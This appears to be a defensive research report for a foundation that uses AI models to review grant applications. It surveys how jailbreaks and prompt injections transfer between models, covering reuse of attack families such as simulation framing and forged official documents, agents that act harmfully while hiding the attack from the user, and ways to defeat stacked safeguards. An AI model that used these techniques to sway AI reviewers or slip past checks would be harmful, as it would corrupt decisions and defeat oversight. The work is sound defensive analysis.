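In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used a program to find strings of characters that made small open models comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the program could not access. GPT-3.5 complied with most of the test requests when the researchers counted a request as successful if any of several strings worked. Claude 2 complied with about 2%.

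Other studies found much less transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried adversarial strings on 13 open models and got inconsistent results. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, used a program to alter images instead of text, using more than 40 open models that accept images. The altered images worked on the models they were optimised for but hardly ever on others, except very closely related ones. Image attacks with a different goal can transfer, though. Hu and colleagues (2025) reported altered images that commercial models misread in the way the attacker intended.

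These attacks came from automated searches that use a model's internal calculations, so they may exploit details that other models lack. Much of the newer evidence concerns attacks that people wrote in fairly ordinary language. A grant applicant would find this kind of attack the easiest to submit.

### The 2026 competition

Dziemian and colleagues describe a large competition that tested transfer. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes and support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

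In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools such as an email or shopping service, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through its screen. The agent was partway through an ordinary job when it read material containing the participant's text. To succeed, the text usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of the attack out of its final reply to the user. In most scenarios a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply.

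Participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. The organisers also switched off the filters that some suppliers put around their models. Real attackers would usually find it harder to succeed, so the competition is a better guide to how models compare than to how often attacks work in practice.

The researchers replayed a sample of 2,679 of these successful attacks, with at most nine from each combination of model and scenario. They ran each attack once on the 13 original models and on two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a second version of Kimi K2. They did not run the screen scenarios on models that cannot read images.

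The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries across the other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 12% to 69%. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on more than 10% of tries against every other model except Opus 4.5, where they worked on 1% to 5%. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on 25% to 64% of tries against other vulnerable models, but on only 1% against Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. The researchers have published 95 attacks that beat Qwen3 VL but none of the closed models.

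The share of the 2,679 attacks that succeeded ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. The Opus 4.5 figure includes attacks participants had found on Opus 4.5 itself. At least half of those worked again, so attacks found on other models can have succeeded on it no more than about 1.7% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, so a supplier's update can stop many attacks that worked on the previous version.

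A failed replay doesn't prove that two models have different weaknesses, since many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. Only 44 attacks came from Opus 4.5, so the rates for that group are uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points either way.

Participants may have raised the transfer rates by taking an idea that worked on one model and adapting it for the next, so some attacks credited to one model may already have been adjusted to suit another. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. This should only partly reassure the foundation, because a determined applicant could adapt a passage across several models in the same way.

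### Why attacks on robust models seem to transfer better

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same attacks, which makes the overlap between models easier to interpret. The agents attempted 18 ordinary tasks on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The researchers planted 35 different texts in each task, one per run, for a total of 630 injections per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to a site the attacker controlled. Across the six models, 948 of 3,780 attacks succeeded (25%).

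Each row of the table except the last shows what share of the injections that worked on one model also worked on each of the others. The last row shows the share of all 630 injections that worked on each model. Models are listed in order of how many injections worked on them, starting with the fewest.

| Injections that worked on | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
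|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 74% | 90% | 81% | 79% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57% | – | 78% | 68% | 72% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56% | 63% | – | 70% | 72% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38% | 42% | 52% | – | 67% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 39% | 48% | 60% | – | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 29% | 39% | 48% | 53% | – |
| All 630 injections | 13% | 17% | 20% | 27% | 30% | 43% |

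Injections that beat GPT-5 worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that beat DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

The transfer rate differs between the two directions because fewer injections worked on GPT-5 than on DeepSeek-R1. Eighty worked on GPT-5 and 273 on DeepSeek-R1, and the table implies that 71 worked on both. Those 71 are 89% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 and 26% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Whenever two models are tested on the same texts, the transfer rate will be higher from the model on which fewer of them worked.

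Only 17% of the injections worked on Llama 4 Maverick, and those that did also worked on the other models 70% of the time on average. Yet the model completed just 22% of the ordinary tasks without an attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5. Many injections may have failed because it was a poor web agent rather than because it detected them.

The size of the overlap is better evidence of shared weakness. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 43% of all injections, so if its failures were unrelated to GPT-5's, about 35 of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5 would also have worked on DeepSeek-R1. About twice that many did. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed on 72 of the same injections, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

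Some of this overlap came from how the attack appeared on the page. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 on DeepSeek-R1. If half of the injections used buttons, as seems likely from the design, the two models' shared susceptibility to buttons would by itself raise the expected overlap from 35 to about 47. In a separate test on the copy of LinkedIn, attack texts succeeded 4% of the time when placed in a random post and 52% of the time when placed in the "About" section of a profile. A foundation that accepts only plain text in a fixed form might therefore remove some of the weaknesses its panel members share, though probably not most of them.

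This calculation is possible for the web agents because they were all tested on the same texts. In the competition, each model's successes came from a different set of texts, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain the asymmetry there. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection could also account for much of the pattern. A text that beats a model which resists 99.5% of attempts is more likely to be strong than one that beats a model which resists 91.5%, because it has passed a stricter test.

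Other studies also find that transfer depends on direction and on the pair of models. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks that a program developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but attacks that worked on weaker models did not necessarily work on the largest. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports success rates of about 90% in both directions between Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek R1 on one set of questions, and much weaker transfer between Qwen2.5-Max and OpenAI's o4-mini. A foundation that chose the first pair for variety would have gained little protection against those attacks. All the models in these comparisons are now old, so the pattern is more useful than the percentages.

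### Families of nearly identical texts

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for universal attacks, meaning texts that worked across tasks and models with only small changes of wording. A program grouped the successful attacks in their replay set by similarity, and the researchers kept the five groups that covered at least three scenarios.

The largest family consists of 63 attacks that tell the agent it is inside a simulation. It worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Another family consists of 11 attacks that use forged official documents claiming to replace the agent's usual rules. It worked in eight scenarios and on five models. A third family worked on nine models and in only three scenarios, so it transferred widely but was not very universal.

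One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family, and each of the next three families also came from a single participant. Only the family that covered three scenarios came from several people, nine in all. The figure of 21 scenarios therefore partly reflects how persistently one person reused a template. The grouping also included only successful attacks, so it gives no success rate. A family of 63 could come from 100 attempts or from 10,000.

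The families show that an attacker doesn't have to develop a new attack from scratch for each target. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 became noticeably more frequent around the time participants discovered templates that worked widely. An applicant with such a template could adapt it to the foundation's application form, test it on several models and submit whichever version swayed most of them.

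### Replays that mostly failed

Attacks from another competition transferred far less often. In LLMail-Inject, participants tried to write an email that would make an AI email assistant carry out an unauthorised action. The assistant had defences such as a separate detector or a language model that screened messages. Participants submitted 461,640 attacks, and 2,018 different texts succeeded completely.

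Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, replayed these texts on models that the participants had never targeted, mainly to test a defence that alters a model's internal processing. With the defence switched off, the texts succeeded in 128 of 2,052 runs (6%) on gpt-oss-20b and 117 of 1,537 runs (8%) on a Qwen3 model.

Transfer was also low between the two models used in the competition itself. Some teams had sent the same text to both models under the same defence. Of the 307 cases in which a text had succeeded on one model, it also succeeded on the other in 44, or 14%. The rate ranged from 5% to 39% depending on the defence. Participants chose which texts to resubmit, so these rates may not be typical of all successful attacks.

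These results suggest that attacks which beat a difficult target do not always transfer. The 2,018 successful texts were about 0.4% of submissions, close to the 0.5% success rate on Claude Opus 4.5, but they transferred much less well than the Opus attacks. One likely reason is that they had to get past particular defences as well as the model. A text written to evade a particular detector isn't necessarily more effective against another model without that detector.

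The wording of the task mattered too. LLMail-Inject included instructions meant to harden the model against attacks, and Russinovich kept them in his replays. When he removed them, the success rate rose to 25%. In most of the failed attacks he analysed, the model noticed the planted instruction and explicitly refused it. Giving each panel member cautious instructions may therefore reduce transfer about as much as changing the model, with almost no extra effort. The benefit may not last, because an attacker who learns the instructions can try to write attacks that get past them.

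### What the percentages are shares of

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their use of different denominators. The same 630 injections give four different transfer rates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Of the injections that beat GPT-5, 89% also beat DeepSeek-R1, while 26% of those that beat DeepSeek-R1 also beat GPT-5. The injections that beat both models make up 25% of those that beat at least one and 11% of all 630. LLMail-Inject's 14% likewise falls to 8% (22 of 285) if each text counts once, instead of once for each direction in which it could have transferred.

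In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define the transfer rate differently, as a share of all prompts, including those that failed on the source model. They used 13 attack methods to generate prompts for four source models, then tried the prompts on three other models. Average transfer ranged from 3.7% to 43.4%, depending on the method.

Suppose an applicant writes 100 passages to sway one model. Twenty of them sway it, and 30 of the 100 sway a second model. Xu and colleagues would report 30% transfer and a "transfer ratio" of 1.5 (30 divided by 20). Neither figure measures how many of the original 20 worked on both models, which could be anywhere from none to all 20.

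A method can have a high transfer ratio even if its prompts rarely work on new models. Only 11% of the prompts from the method with the survey's highest ratio, 2.6, worked on the new models. The ratio was high because the prompts had worked even less often on the models they were written for.

A method can succeed often without producing prompts that transfer well. In the survey, one method that makes many variations on ready-made templates succeeded 52% of the time on average when the researchers aimed it directly at each of ten models. When they tried its finished prompts on other models, the rate was 8%.

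The right denominator depends on whether applicants can test passages before submitting them. If they submit only passages that have already swayed one model, the relevant figure is the share of those passages that also sway the others. If they submit untested passages, the share of all passages that sway both models is the better guide to the foundation's risk.

### Figures for newer models

Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models, because such results go out of date quickly. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested late-2026 models in *Climbing the Hill*. They trained an attack-writing model against GPT-5.6 Terra, and it also succeeded against six models it had not trained on. On one of these, GPT-6 Luna, at least one of ten texts worked in 47.3% of test cases.

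This result shows that the ability to write attacks transfers between models. The program wrote new texts for each test case, so the result doesn't measure how often one text would sway two of these models. An applicant with such a program could write a separate passage for each model on a mixed panel, as long as the passages did not interfere with one another.

Imperfect transfer can also distort safety comparisons between models. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan tested a new model with an automated attacker it had trained against Claude models. The report advises caution in comparing results across models, partly for this reason. If the attacker's attacks transfer poorly, a model from another supplier may look safer than it is. A foundation that uses such results to pick its panel could choose members that resist attacks designed for Claude but are vulnerable to attacks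 designed for the members themselves.

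## Why attacks transfer between models

The foundation can test its panel only on attacks it already knows about. To judge how the members would cope with future attacks, the foundation needs to know why one text works on several models. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different advice on choosing panel members.

### Four explanations and what they predict

A language model turns each word or word fragment in a text into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and revises it in each layer. Two models may organise their representations similarly, for example by placing questions about budgets close together and far from requests for poems. An attack that exploits this organisation should work on any model that shares it, whoever built it.

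A second explanation is that models learn from much the same text and so pick up the same weaknesses. The idea comes from research on image recognition. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that different models tend to learn similar "non-robust features". These patterns help a model find the right answer on ordinary data, but an attacker can alter them without changing anything a person would think important. For example, if successful proposals in the training data often contained a stock phrase, models trained on that data might treat the phrase as a sign of quality, and an applicant could add it to a worthless proposal.

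Developers also use similar methods to train their models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which may leave similar gaps. Some attacks may not need a technical flaw. An attacker can claim authority or give a plausible reason for a request, and any model that follows instructions well may comply.

| Explanation | Models that should fail together | Evidence that would count against it |
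|---|---|---|
| Similar internal representations | Those that organise ordinary text alike | Similar models that fall for different attacks |
| Shared training data | Those that learned from the same text, even if they differ inside | Equally strong transfer between models with little data in common |
| Similar safety training | Those that learned to refuse in the same way | Equally strong transfer between models with very different safety training |
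| Persuasion and authority | Almost all that follow instructions well | Persuasive texts that work only on closely related models |

More than one explanation may be right. Shared data, for instance, could be what makes internal representations similar.

### Measuring similarity across 20 models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the first explanation on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 attack texts, and collected ten responses to each text from every model, about two million in all. Another language model scored each response from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a fully helpful answer.

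An attack's strength on a model is its average score over the ten responses, and it counts as a success if its best score is at least 0.5. The two measures can differ a lot, because the scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one text in five. An attack that scores 1 once and 0 nine times is a success with a strength of only 0.1, and would seldom win a majority of five identical copies of the model.

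To measure similarity, the researchers gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation at the end of each one, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest. Two models are similar if their lists of neighbours largely agree:

similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on at least one list.

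If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Lists drawn at random would share about one neighbour, for a similarity of 0.005. Measured values rarely exceeded 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours.

They then measured how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Their transfer score is the chance that a random attack that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a random attack that failed on the second. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They averaged the scores for the two directions. Their 380 pairs are 190 different pairings, each counted once in each direction.

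Highly similar pairs of models never showed weak transfer. Dissimilar pairs varied, and some scored as high as similar ones. High similarity was therefore a reliable warning sign in this sample, but dissimilar models could still share weaknesses.

The transfer score doesn't measure how often attacks transfer. If 1,000 attacks worked on one model and only the ten strongest also worked on another, the score in that direction would be a perfect 1, even though 99% of the attacks failed to transfer. The foundation therefore can't use these scores to estimate how often its members would fail together.

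Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer rose with similarity much more consistently. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship strengthens as models get larger. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 pairings, and three of the six are successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation as loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. Models from the same family were more alike, as one would expect if they had learned from the same data or from each other's outputs. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether similar representations or this shared history cause the transfer.

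### Training one model on another's answers

The researchers therefore tried changing the similarity in three pairs of models from different families by training one model on the other's answers to harmless requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair (from about 44 shared neighbours to 59) and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Attacks that were strong on the retrained model then worked better on the model that had supplied the answers, whether the attacks were ready-made or developed on the retrained model.

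None of the supplied answers responded to a harmful request, so the retrained model had no examples of how the other model handled one. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit something deeper than gaps in safety training. The experiment is good evidence that some kind of similarity causes transfer, but weaker evidence that internal representations are the cause, because the training also changed how the model words its answers and interprets instructions. Transfer also did not rise exactly in step with similarity during training, perhaps because the researchers measured similarity at only one layer. They tested only three pairs of models, with one training setup.

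If one supplier trains its model on another's outputs, the two models could therefore share weaknesses even if those outputs are entirely innocent.

### Models that behave alike but differ inside

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show with a simple model that text attacks can transfer perfectly between networks whose internal representations don't line up. Write the first network's output for an input *x* as

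f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is the internal representation and *w* is the set of weights that turns it into an output. Now build a second network that rotates the representation and adjusts the weights to compensate. Both networks give the same output for every input, so any text that fools one also fools the other.

The result is different if the attacker can add a disturbance δ directly to the representation. This changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where *Q* is the rotation between their representations. If *Q* is random and δ is chosen to do the most damage to the first network, its effect on the second is typically about √(2/(πH)) times as large, where *H* is the number of values in the representation. This is about 1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, where *H* is 4,096.

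Experiments on real models largely matched this prediction. Attacks on the internals of one language model mostly failed on independently developed models, but transferred consistently among 13 versions of a single Llama 3 model at different stages of fine-tuning. Text attacks could transfer more widely. Some that were developed on pairs of models that accept both images and text had success rates from 0% to 100% on 14 other such models. Success seemed higher when the models were built on the same language model.

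The distinction may also explain why altered images transfer so poorly. Each of these models has its own component for converting images into internal representations, so altering an image is much like disturbing the internals of one model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, contrasts this with text, which reaches different models in a common form.

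Gupta and colleagues show that text attacks can transfer without aligned representations, a result that can be reconciled with Angell and colleagues' findings. Rotating a set of points doesn't change the distances between them, so the two networks in the example would have identical lists of neighbours, and Angell's measure would give them a similarity of 1. That measure may be detecting that two models treat the same texts as alike, which is close to saying that they behave alike.

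Gupta and colleagues suggest that this likeness comes from shared training data, since modern models all learn from something close to the whole internet. The explanation is plausible, but none of their experiments varied the pretraining data while keeping everything else the same, so it still needs that test.

### Refusal and the words that trigger it

A listener at Angell's talk questioned the similarity measure, arguing that a model would represent harmless text almost identically just before and just after refusal training, yet respond very differently to harmful requests. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker measure of similarity, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the example. The sample contained no such pair, because all 20 models in the study had already had instruction training. If a foundation's panel included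 one model specially trained to resist attacks, that model might score as highly similar to the others and still fail on different texts.

Ball and colleagues studied refusal directly. They relied on work by Arditi and colleagues, who averaged a model's internal representations over many harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is the model's "refusal direction". Adding it to the model's internal state makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

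The attacks in this study were suffixes, strings of apparent nonsense that follow a request. For each of four small or older models, the researchers generated 10,000 suffixes and tried each one on 99 requests other than the one it was made for. On every model, suffixes that moved the internal state further from refusal succeeded more often. On three of the four, requests that produced a weaker refusal signal before the suffix was added were also easier targets, once the analysis controlled for the other factors. Whether two requests had similar meanings made little difference.

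Most of this evidence concerns universality rather than transfer. The researchers tested transfer on only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Suffixes made on Llama worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama, and those that pushed further away from refusal again did better. Too few suffixes made on Qwen succeeded on Llama for the analysis to find anything.

It is unclear whether all jailbreaks work by the same mechanism. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) derived a correction to a model's internal state from one class of jailbreak and found that it also weakened different classes, which suggests a shared mechanism. However, predictors of jailbreak success that use a model's internal state have tended to work only on the family of attacks they were trained on, which suggests that jailbreaks work in several ways.

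*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that attacks fail to transfer because they fit the details of one model too closely, so another model can still recognise the harmful intent. The researchers deleted words one at a time to estimate how much each affected a model's reading of a request's intent. In their main example, a Llama 2 model without safety training gave every word about equal weight, while the safety-trained version put 58% of the weight on the two words that revealed the harmful purpose. Adding an attack text reduced the weight on those two words to 15%, with 63% going to the attack text. On a larger Llama 2 model, the same text received only 35% of the weight, and the two words received 26%.

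This is a single example on two superseded models, but the models are closely related, so it seems at odds with the finding that similar models share attacks. The kind of attack may explain the difference. Angell and colleagues drew their main results from a fixed collection of jailbreaks, while Lin and colleagues examined texts tailored to one model.

### Ordinary persuasion

The best evidence that persuasion helps explain transfer comes from comparing types of attack. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the 2026 version of the study by Angell and colleagues, reports that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. Persona-style jailbreaks use ordinary language to present a request as, for example, coming from an authority or serving an educational purpose, while ciphers disguise the request's wording.

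The paper treats this as support for shared representations, reasoning that ordinary language draws on what models have in common. The persuasion explanation predicts the same result. A more mundane possibility, which Angell mentioned in the talk, is that a model doesn't understand a disguised request well enough to give a useful answer. The scoring would count that as a failed attack even though the model didn't resist it.

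Comparing persuasive attacks on similar and dissimilar pairs of models could separate the explanations. If persuasion is enough by itself, similarity should make little difference to how well these attacks transfer. The strong transfer between some dissimilar pairs is compatible with that, as is the success of forged official documents against five models in the 2026 competition.

Persuasion probably matters more to the grant panel than refusal. A member asked to vote on a weak project isn't facing a dangerous request, so its refusal training may never affect its vote. It would use its ordinary judgement to assess an application that falsely claims a national academy's endorsement, and five quite different models could all find that claim convincing. Requiring members to verify endorsements would then help more than replacing one model with another.

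### Using similarity to choose members

The foundation could use similarity scores to rule out pairs of models, but no one has established what score is too high. A low score also doesn't prove that two models have different weaknesses. Computing the score requires access to a model's internals, so the foundation could compare open models itself but would have to rely on suppliers for closed ones.

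Measuring models' internal representations might eventually allow more specific warnings. Tan and colleagues used the representations of one Llama 2 model to predict, with about 75% accuracy, whether a jailbreak would transfer to fine-tuned versions of it. But the evidence in this section comes from models that have since been superseded. None had more than 70 billion parameters, and the suffix study used none larger than 13 billion. Angell said in the talk that suffix attacks no longer work well on most models. The findings about attacks in ordinary language are more likely to hold for current systems, though frontier models may also respond differently to those attacks.

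If the foundation can count how often two models fail on the same texts, that count is better evidence than a similarity score. The foundation should treat models that fail on the same texts as alike, even if they look dissimilar inside. Similarity scores are most useful for attacks that nobody has written yet. Applicants could also use them to choose the open model that most resembles the panel's members and practice on it.

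## What mixing models costs the attacker

A determined attacker could probably capture any panel eventually, so a mixed panel is worth having if it is harder to capture than a uniform one. The difficulty consists of the attempts, money, skill, access and risk of detection that a capture requires. An attacker can often trade one of these for another. For example, testing texts on their own computers takes more computing but reduces the number of submissions that the panel's operators might detect. Similarly, a skilled writer may need ten attempts where a crude program needs thousands.

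Mixing models should make some parts of the attack harder than others. To find one text that sways five different models, the applicant has to test each candidate text on all five, and fewer will pass. The applicant also has to find out which models the panel uses and get access to each of them, and a supplier may notice an account that sends thousands of hostile texts. If a text sways only two of the five members, the other three leave written objections for someone to read. The attack may require hardly any more skill if a program does the searching.

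### Three ways to measure joint failure

Suppose the foundation hires a security firm to test two members that run on different models. For each of 100 weak applications, the firm looks for one passage that sways the budget agent and another that sways the ethics agent. This shows which applications an attacker could get past each member, using a new passage each time. The firm could instead show every passage to both members and count how many sway both. Or it could attack the whole panel, with its voting rule in place, and count the captures.

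Alotaibi and Ahmed show that none of these measurements can replace another. If every application can get past both agents, but never with the same text, the firm could find complete overlap with the first method and none with the second. Testing the same texts on both agents can also understate what an attacker could achieve by aiming at both, because the texts were written to sway only one. Only an attack on the whole panel measures what the foundation will face, and its result holds only for the kind of attacker the firm imitates.

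Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that an earlier version of their work missed this distinction by attacking each defence separately and then describing the defences as failing on the same inputs.

### Seven safeguards around one model

The experiment used all three methods on a chatbot with seven safeguards, and an attacker had to get past all of them. The safeguards were a filter for improbable wording, a statistical check for odd strings, a "guard" model that classified requests and replies, two detectors that read the chatbot's internal representations, an added instruction that encouraged refusal, and a method that ran several slightly scrambled copies of the request and took a vote.

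The main chatbot was Vicuna-7B, a small model with weak safety training. For each of 100 harmful requests, a program used details of how a safeguard worked to search for a wording that would beat it. The researchers ran every search three times from different random starting points.

Two safeguards might let the same requests through simply because the chatbot answers those requests readily. To get a baseline, the researchers also ran the attack three times with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62. The correlation between two safeguards would have to be higher than that to show that the safeguards themselves share a weakness.

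No pair's correlation was clearly above the baseline. Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five were above the baseline, by at most 0.026, but the baseline varied from 0.56 to 0.66 between pairs of runs. When the researchers held constant how easily each request succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

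This negative result shows that a correlation of 0.6 can arise without any weakness specific to the pair, so a foundation that measured such a correlation between two panel members couldn't conclude that the two models were especially alike. The result doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently.

Safeguards can also fail together simply because they block almost nothing. When every safeguard was tested on the same 800 attack texts, the wording filter and one of the internal detectors blocked none, so their failures were perfectly correlated even though they had nothing else in common. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 texts, while the guard model blocked 786. Two grant reviewers who approve almost everything would look perfectly correlated for the same reason. To detect this, the foundation should also show its members the same applications without the hostile text.

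The guard model provided nearly all the protection, so the researchers also attacked the other six safeguards together. The attack succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the strongest of the six alone. Adding the other five safeguards therefore lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points. The researchers tested four pairs, and none resisted the attack better than its stronger member did alone.

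Counting only the requests that had beaten all six safeguards separately would have predicted 47% instead of 57%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interactions between safeguards, but luck in the search could explain much of it. Without any safeguard, a single run succeeded on 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs would both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67,

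or 67% of requests. Requiring success twice lowers the figure by seven points even though nothing is defending the chatbot, and the gaps for the four pairs of safeguards were seven to nine points. A security firm that attacks the foundation's members separately and counts only the applications that get past all of them will therefore make the panel look safer than it is.

The guard model looked like the strongest safeguard in these searches, letting through only 3% of attacks. The researchers then tried a second kind of attack, in which a language model read the chatbot's replies and reworded the request. This attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, with a median of 24 tries per request instead of 720. It did worse than the original search against every other safeguard.

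Adding safeguards also increased refusals of harmless requests. All seven together refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, although only 60 of those requests had been refused by at least one safeguard working alone. A panel that gives every member a veto may reject more good applications than tests of its individual members suggest.

The study's methods apply to panels more readily than its percentages do. Both chatbots it covers are small and long superseded. On the second, Llama 2 7B Chat, the attack succeeded on only about 15 requests in 100, and the baseline correlation varied too much between runs to be useful. The study also tested jailbreaks against safeguards around one chatbot, so the foundation can't use it to predict how different models would vote on the same application.

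### Breaking a population of models with a few texts

An attacker can break a group of models with a few texts that each work on some of them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measure this with what they call systemic adversarial robustness, the smallest number of texts that together break a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models in the group. A model counts as broken if at least one of the texts works on it. If breaking all five models in a group takes at least two texts, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. The score is 0.2 if one text breaks all five, and 1 if each model needs its own text.

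Finding the smallest set of texts is impractical for large groups, so a program approximates it. The program looks for a text that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside and repeats the search on the rest. If every search found the best available text, the program would need at most 1 + ln *t* times the minimum number of texts, where *t* is the number of models to break. For six models that factor is about 2.8. Real searches miss some texts, so a better attacker might need fewer than the program did.

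The researchers tried this on 100 harmful requests with two groups of open models. One had five Qwen models and one Llama model, none of them safety-trained. The other had eight models from five developers, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The program could make up to 60,000 queries per request. The researchers then trained the models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6, repeating the attack each time. The table shows their scores converted to the average number of texts per request.

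| Models | Texts to break a majority | Texts to break all |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, original | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Six models, after DeepSeek-R1 training | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Six models, after further Claude training | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models, original | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Eight models, after DeepSeek-R1 training | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Eight models, after further Claude training | 1.8 | 3.8 |

When the program couldn't break enough models, the researchers counted one text per model, so the averages include some failed attacks.

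Mixing models made the attack harder here. The group from five developers took more texts to break than the group dominated by Qwen, although safety training may account for part of that difference. Training the models on the same teacher's answers removed some of the protection. In a third group, of ten smaller models, this training reduced the number of texts needed to break 85% of the group by 15%, but reduced the models' average resistance to individual attacks by only 5.3%. A foundation that tested each model separately would have missed most of that change.

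These counts describe a population, such as fifty foundations that each use a single model, better than they describe a panel. An attacker can send each foundation whichever text works there, but an applicant to one panel has to win three votes with a single application. An average of 1.1 texts for a majority suggests that one text was usually enough, but an average of 2.7 means that the applicant would often have to combine several texts, and the experiment didn't test whether combined texts still work. The attacks in the main tests were also strings of near-nonsense added to harmful requests, and such strings are easier to filter out than a persuasive paragraph in a project description.

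### A panel of three commercial models

The web-agent tests by Korgul and colleagues let us work out how a mixed panel would have done on one fixed set of texts. Suppose that a panel has three members, running on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that a text sways a member if it worked on that model in the tests. Of the 630 texts, 80 worked on GPT-5, 128 on Claude and about 192 on Gemini.

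The transfer rates given earlier imply that 72 texts worked on both GPT-5 and Claude, 63 on both GPT-5 and Gemini, and 92 on both Claude and Gemini. The correlation between GPT-5 and Claude follows from the identity for joint failure:

r = (72/630 − 0.127 × 0.203) / √(0.127 × 0.873 × 0.203 × 0.797) ≈ 0.66.

It is 0.40 for GPT-5 and Gemini, and 0.45 for Claude and Gemini.

The number of texts that worked on all three models doesn't appear in the published results, but the overlaps confine it to a narrow range. It can't exceed 63, the smallest of the three overlaps. Nor can it be below 55, because the 72 texts shared with Claude and the 63 shared with Gemini must all fit among the 80 that worked on GPT-5, and 72 + 63 − 80 = 55. Call the number *T*. Adding the three overlaps counts each of these *T* texts three times, so the number that sway at least two members is

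72 + 63 + 92 − 2T = 227 − 2T,

which is between 101 and 117.

| Panel | Texts that sway a majority | Texts that sway all three |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical copies of GPT-5 | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Three identical copies of Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Three identical copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| One of each, as measured | 16.0–18.6% | 8.7–10.0% |
| One of each, if their failures were independent | 11.1% | 0.8% |

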